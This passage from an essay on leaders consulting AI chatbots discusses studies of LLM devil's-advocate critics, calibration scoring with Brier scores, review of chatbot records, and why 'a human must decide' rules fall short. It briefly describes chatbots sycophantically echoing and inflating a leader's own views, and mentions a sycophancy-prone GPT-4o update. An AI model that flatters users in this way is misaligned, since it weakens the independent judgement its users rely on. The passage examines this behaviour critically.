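The results were less promising when some members had power over another. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 groups, each with three people playing senior staff and one playing a junior who favoured a different option. An AI joined some discussions and raised counterarguments at intervals.

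Juniors were more satisfied when the AI argued against the majority. One said they no longer felt like the only person who stood out. But one senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," and the groups' final decisions were largely unchanged.

In another version, the junior could privately send an objection to the AI, which reworded it and posted it as its own. Lee and colleagues hoped this would protect juniors, but the juniors felt less safe than without any AI, apparently because they watched the seniors dismiss their ideas. The minister might take her analyst's warning about the treaty less seriously if it came through a chatbot than if he told her himself.

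The seniors in this experiment were only playing a role, and neither task had a right answer, so the majority may have been justified in keeping its position. But the experiment shows how easily people with power can disregard an AI critic.

#### What the critic should attack

An AI critic may help more by challenging another AI's advice than by challenging the group's own opinion. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. An AI model gave the groups recommendations that were right about two thirds of the time. A chatbot running on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, then argued against either the recommendation or the group's majority view.

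Groups became better at judging when to follow the recommendation if the chatbot criticized it and replied to their arguments. Criticizing the majority view had no significant effect. The groups that improved performed best in the experiment, but their members rated their own performance lowest. Good criticism can make people feel they have done badly, so a leader who keeps only the tools that make her feel capable may discard tools that improve her decisions.

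#### A critic with an off switch

An AI critic can give a leader independent criticism in time for her to act on it, but she loses nothing by ignoring it. She can also turn the critic off, and is most likely to do so when she feels sure of herself.

Suppose an AI critic persuades a leader to drop 40% of her bad plans whenever she uses it. If she uses it for 90% of the plans she has doubts about, it will stop 36% of the bad ones among them. If she uses it for only 20% of the plans she feels sure about, it will stop 8%. An optional critic therefore helps a doubtful leader much more than an overconfident one. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) also describes a hypothetical vicious circle in which too much criticism could overload users, making them dissatisfied and less willing to use the critic.

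A government could make the critic harder to ignore by giving someone other than the minister control over it. The cabinet secretary might receive a copy of every serious objection, and the minister might have to answer it in writing before her order took effect. But she would lose a private place to test half-formed ideas, and might move those conversations to her own phone.

### A better way to consult

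Most of the steps Kompella recommends in TechTarget need no new technology. They are professional advice, not experimental findings, but other evidence bears on several of them.

The minister would write down her view before she opens the chatbot. Otherwise she may forget that she was only 60% confident on Monday. This is risky because, in an experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, people who had already taken a position put most of their effort into defending it. Kompella suggests labelling the view as a hypothesis. She could also keep the note private and add what would change her mind.

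She would then ask someone who doesn't know her preference to question the chatbot. She might tell an official only that the government is considering its options in the strait, and have him use an account with no record of her earlier conversations. He can't reveal an opinion he hasn't heard, although he may guess it if she has been giving belligerent speeches.

Someone else would ask for the strongest case against the closure, in a new conversation or with a different model. Kompella also recommends presenting the same facts in favourable, neutral and unfavourable terms. Each version needs several runs. If the chatbot puts the chance of success at 75%, 60% and 40% depending on the wording, the minister shouldn't take the 75% to her cabinet.

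It makes sense to consult people before and after asking the AI. If the admiral gives his opinion first, the chatbot's answer can't have influenced it, and when he reads that answer afterward, he may notice that it leaves out the treaty. Kompella would also name a particular person to challenge the plan, someone with access to the evidence and enough status to disagree without being punished.

At least one adviser should not use the model that the others use. If five advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average is only as accurate as that of about 1.2 independent advisers. Replacing one of them with an equally accurate adviser whose errors are unrelated to the others' raises that number to 1.7 with a simple average, or to 2.2 if the leader gives the new adviser's estimate nearly half the weight.

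### Keeping score

Even after taking these steps, the minister can only tell whether her confidence has become more accurate by writing down probabilities and comparing them with what happens.

The Brier score is a standard way to check a leader's confidence against what happened. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Friedman's test of security officials used similar scoring.

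The minister said 90% for each of her ten judgements, and six came true. Each success scores (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and each failure scores (0 − 0.9)², or 0.81. Her average is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. With the same successes and failures, other forecasts would have scored as follows:

| Forecast each time | Brier score if 60% come true |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.33 |
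| 100% | 0.40 |

She does best by giving her true success rate. If she says x and is right a proportion p of the time, her expected score is:

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

The last term is the penalty for miscalibration, which is zero when x equals p. For the minister it is (0.9 − 0.6)², or 0.09. The other 0.24 reflects how little she knows about which judgements will come true, so she can reduce it with better information but not by lowering her confidence. If she could split her judgements into two equal groups, one that comes true 90% of the time and one that comes true 30% of the time, and forecast those percentages, she would still be right about 60% overall but would score 0.15.

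Brier scores can also show whether consulting the AI makes her confidence more accurate. She could record one probability before each consultation and another afterwards. If she usually goes from 60% to 90% but is still right only 60% of the time, her score gets worse by 0.09, and the consultations are inflating her confidence. If she is right 90% of the time after the same increase, she has good reason to trust the chatbot.

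Scoring would also make it harder for an adviser to hide a small chance of disaster. The rational sycophant in Axelrod and Page's model gained by supporting plans that usually succeed. If the minister scored his forecasts, he would do best by honestly reporting that the closure had a 10% chance of starting a war. She could then work out that the plan was not worth the risk.

The main difficulty is collecting enough forecasts. Even if a leader's 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time in the long run, a set of 50 could easily contain anywhere from 41 to 49 successes. The minister can't test her judgment by closing a strait 50 times, but she can forecast smaller events, such as whether the neighbour will recall its ambassador by Friday. Consistently poor results would be a warning, though good results wouldn't prove that she can predict a war.

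#### Does calibration training work?

There is good evidence that people can learn to forecast better. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues tested a course on probability that took less than an hour. They tested it during a four-year series of tournaments on forecasting world politics, sponsored by the US intelligence community. People who took the course had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those who didn't.

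An improvement of that size would bring the minister's score down from 0.33 to about 0.30, still worse than saying 50% every time. She would need regular feedback as well as a course. The tournament participants had volunteered to make forecasts and have them scored, but a minister who has staked her career on one prediction may find it harder to apply what she learned.

### Records and reviews

If a government keeps its leaders' conversations with chatbots, a reviewer can see how a decision developed. In the minister's case, the reviewer could check whether she ever asked a neutral question, whether any answer mentioned the treaty, and when she switched from asking whether the plan would work to asking how to sell it. Together with her written probabilities, these conversations would be much better evidence than the anonymous accounts and selected answers the public has seen so far.

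Before a minister makes a decision that is hard to reverse, such as going to war, someone outside her chain of command could read her conversations with the AI, looking for missing facts and leading questions. The reviewer would need security clearance and protection from dismissal. Complete records would also attract foreign spies, and a minister who expected her opponents to read them might stop asking honest questions. It is unknown how much review would improve decisions.

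Institutions can also test the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators require companies to test for sycophancy before releasing a model. A ministry could also run its own check after every update by presenting the chatbot with a fixed set of problems, each from opposite points of view. Such a check might have caught the change to GPT-4o in April 2025.

### Why "a human must decide" doesn't solve the problem

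After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported the remark in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), but the written statements from the talks didn't include any such agreement.

A rule like this guards against a machine that launches an attack by itself. It could also help when an AI makes an error that a human can spot. If an AI mistakes a fishing boat for a warship, an officer who looks at the picture may stop the strike.

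The minister fully complies with the rule. She chose the plan, asked the questions and gave the order, and no machine acted without her. The rule relies on her judgement being a separate check on the AI, but the AI's answers reflected her opinion and then influenced it. Kompella similarly argues that a human in the loop is an inadequate safeguard in companies when that person has framed the question, chosen the evidence and already knows which answer they want.

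Suppose a person makes every decision herself, but an AI advises her and gives bad advice in 20 of every 100 decisions. If she has formed a separate opinion and catches 14 of those errors, six get through. But if all 20 errors consist of agreeing with her own mistakes, she has no reason to question the advice, and all 20 get through.

A rule that specifies what the human must do before deciding would be more useful than one that only requires human control, because it could test the human's confidence. For an act that could start a war, the rule might require the minister to state her probability of success, and require a second official with the power to delay the order to make a separate estimate without seeing her conversations with the AI. If she said 90% and the second official said 50%, they would have to explain the difference before the order went ahead. The test would be weaker if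 the second official deferred to her or had consulted the same model.
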